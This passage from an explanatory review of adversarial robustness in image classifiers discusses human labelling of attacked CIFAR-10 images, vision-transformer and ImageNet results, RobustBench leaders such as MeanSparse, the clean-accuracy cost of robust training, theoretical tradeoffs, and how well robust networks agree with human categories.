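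To see whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the images they labelled. The researchers counted 727 of the labelled images as invalid because too few people recognised their original class. In 39% of these, most people and the network chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%.

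The perturbation budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a person sees in a 32-by-32 image, and a benchmark that uses the original label then counts a reasonable answer as wrong. But the match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must have mislabelled at least 11% of the clean versions too. Those errors would account for about three of the nine and a half points they lost. The paper also acknowledges that the attack was aimed at the network, not at people.

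### Vision transformers and ImageNet

Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer with 302 million weights to exceed the scaling study's score. Its accuracy was 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, though their detailed table lists the AutoAttack figure as 74.94%. They used 50 million generated images and trained for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, a total of 500 million images counting repeats, the same as for the best wide ResNet.

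Longer training made a large difference, raising the same transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack to 72.17% after 2,000 epochs. Wu and colleagues got this gain without early stopping, testing the last checkpoint each time, so with this many images robust overfitting no longer cancelled the benefit of longer training. A smaller transformer with 85 million weights reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, slightly more than the 267-million-weight ResNet of Wang, Pang and colleagues.

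The transformers were also trained with a different optimiser, Lion, because the usual one worked badly for them. Wu and colleagues tried Lion on a wide ResNet and gained only 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the result.

Kurakin and colleagues failed to make multi-step training work on ImageNet in 2016, but large networks now train successfully on it with only three PGD steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four such networks, all trained at the customary budget of 4/255.

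| ImageNet network | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These results come from a sample of 1,000 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about three points either way. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule than the others, so its low score is not due to size alone. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, are only two points apart.

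More data does less for networks without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, mostly ordinary ones, on changes such as coloured masks, added objects and weather effects. According to their fit, these changes cause errors on about 36% of previously correct images for a model trained on 1.2 million images, and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so even this drop overstates the effect of data alone.

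### The best current scores

According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The transformer of Wu and colleagues is about 0.3 points less robust, but its clean accuracy is two points higher. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

The leading entry uses MeanSparse, published by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues in 2024. MeanSparse adds an operation after the activation functions of a network that is already robust, without any new adversarial training. The network here is a wide ResNet with the same design as the best one in the scaling study. The operation replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. With an average of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, 2.3 becomes 2 and 2.6 stays as it is. The idea is that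 small variations carry little information about the image but an attacker can exploit them. MeanSparse also leads the lists for CIFAR-100, with 44.78%, and ImageNet, with 62.12%.

MeanSparse improves on the scaling study's 73.71% by 1.6 points, but this gain needs a stronger test. Within the threshold the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is shattered, and AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of such defences, as it did with k-winners-take-all. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, to keep new defences from overfitting to AutoAttack. An obvious first test would be BPDA with the identity in place of the operation.

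Generated data also casts doubt on the highest CIFAR-10 scores. Pan and Yao warn that hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the boundary between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is. They cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues on the similarity between generated and test images. Similarity alone is not a flaw, since any good training set resembles the test set. The concern is more serious if a generator reproduces near copies of test images, or if someone expects the same gain on a problem that has no such generator. It is less of a concern for the ImageNet results, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel examined used no additional data.

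### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from an ordinary network with a matching architecture and from the best ordinary network on each dataset.

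| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Matching architecture | Exact matches only | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The matched comparison better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have other advantages. Bunzel could not find exact matches for about half of the robust networks and used similar architectures instead. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten matches were exact.

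The averages include many old networks. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, the ten most robust networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. But about a quarter of the 98 used extra data, and the matched ordinary networks generally did not. An ordinary network trained with the same extra images might also be more accurate, so the actual loss in accuracy could be larger than the table shows.

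### Is the cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which near-perfect clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy. In a version of their example, one input value matches the label 95% of the time. Many others are only weakly related to the label, but together they predict it almost perfectly. A small perturbation can make all the weak values look exactly as they would in a clean input from the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to rely on the weak values, so its robust accuracy is at most (0.95/0.05) × 1%, or 19%.

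*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a conflict among linear classifiers, but the argument applies to any classifier. The paper also discusses a later example by Nakkiran in which the conflict does come from using linear classifiers. Nakkiran concluded that robustness may require more complex models.

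Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the L-infinity norm. Perturbations of up to 8/255 can make two images identical only if they are within 0.063 of each other. Some classifier can therefore label all the training images correctly under every allowed perturbation. They attributed the remaining problem to training methods, which fail to find such a classifier that also works on new images.

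The human study complicates this argument. If a perturbation within the budget makes an image of a horse look like something else to most people, a classifier that still labels it "horse" is robust by the benchmark's definition, but its label doesn't match what most people see. This can happen even when the dataset images are far apart.

Morris and colleagues study how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary by comparing the best classifier for attacked data with the best one for clean data. They assume two classes, unlimited data and a classifier that can take any shape. If the clean boundary is smooth, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, because adversarial training favours shorter boundaries and tends to round off corners. Their examples suggest that neither rate can be improved. The best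 earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) for d input values, which is almost 1 for a CIFAR-10 image whatever the value of ε.

This result advances the theory but is of little use for understanding the networks in the table. The constants can grow with the number of input values. With finite data, the theorem requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a number with more than 6,900 digits. The theorem also applies to small budgets, whereas the budget in Tsipras and colleagues' example is large enough to make the weak values of the two classes indistinguishable.

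The experiments with additional data are more informative about real images. In the wide ResNet, generated images raised clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.5, so much of the earlier loss came from too little data or poor training. Within a given setup, clean accuracy still depends on the training settings. When Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES weight β from 3 to 6 on their smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy did not improve.

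### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik and colleagues used the four ImageNet networks listed earlier to test whether networks that resist small perturbations also classify unfamiliar images more like people do. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one network confidently assigned to one class and the other to a different class. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

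On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks tested agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority opinion of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and each human choice therefore matches exactly one of them. The narrow range around that average shows that people did not consistently side with any one network.

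A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network's agreement with people was not clearly related to its clean or robust accuracy. The study did not include ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training raised or lowered agreement. In earlier work on smaller images, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

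These pictures lie outside the small regions around natural images that adversarial training covers. The networks' category boundaries outside those regions can therefore differ from people's without lowering robust accuracy on ImageNet.
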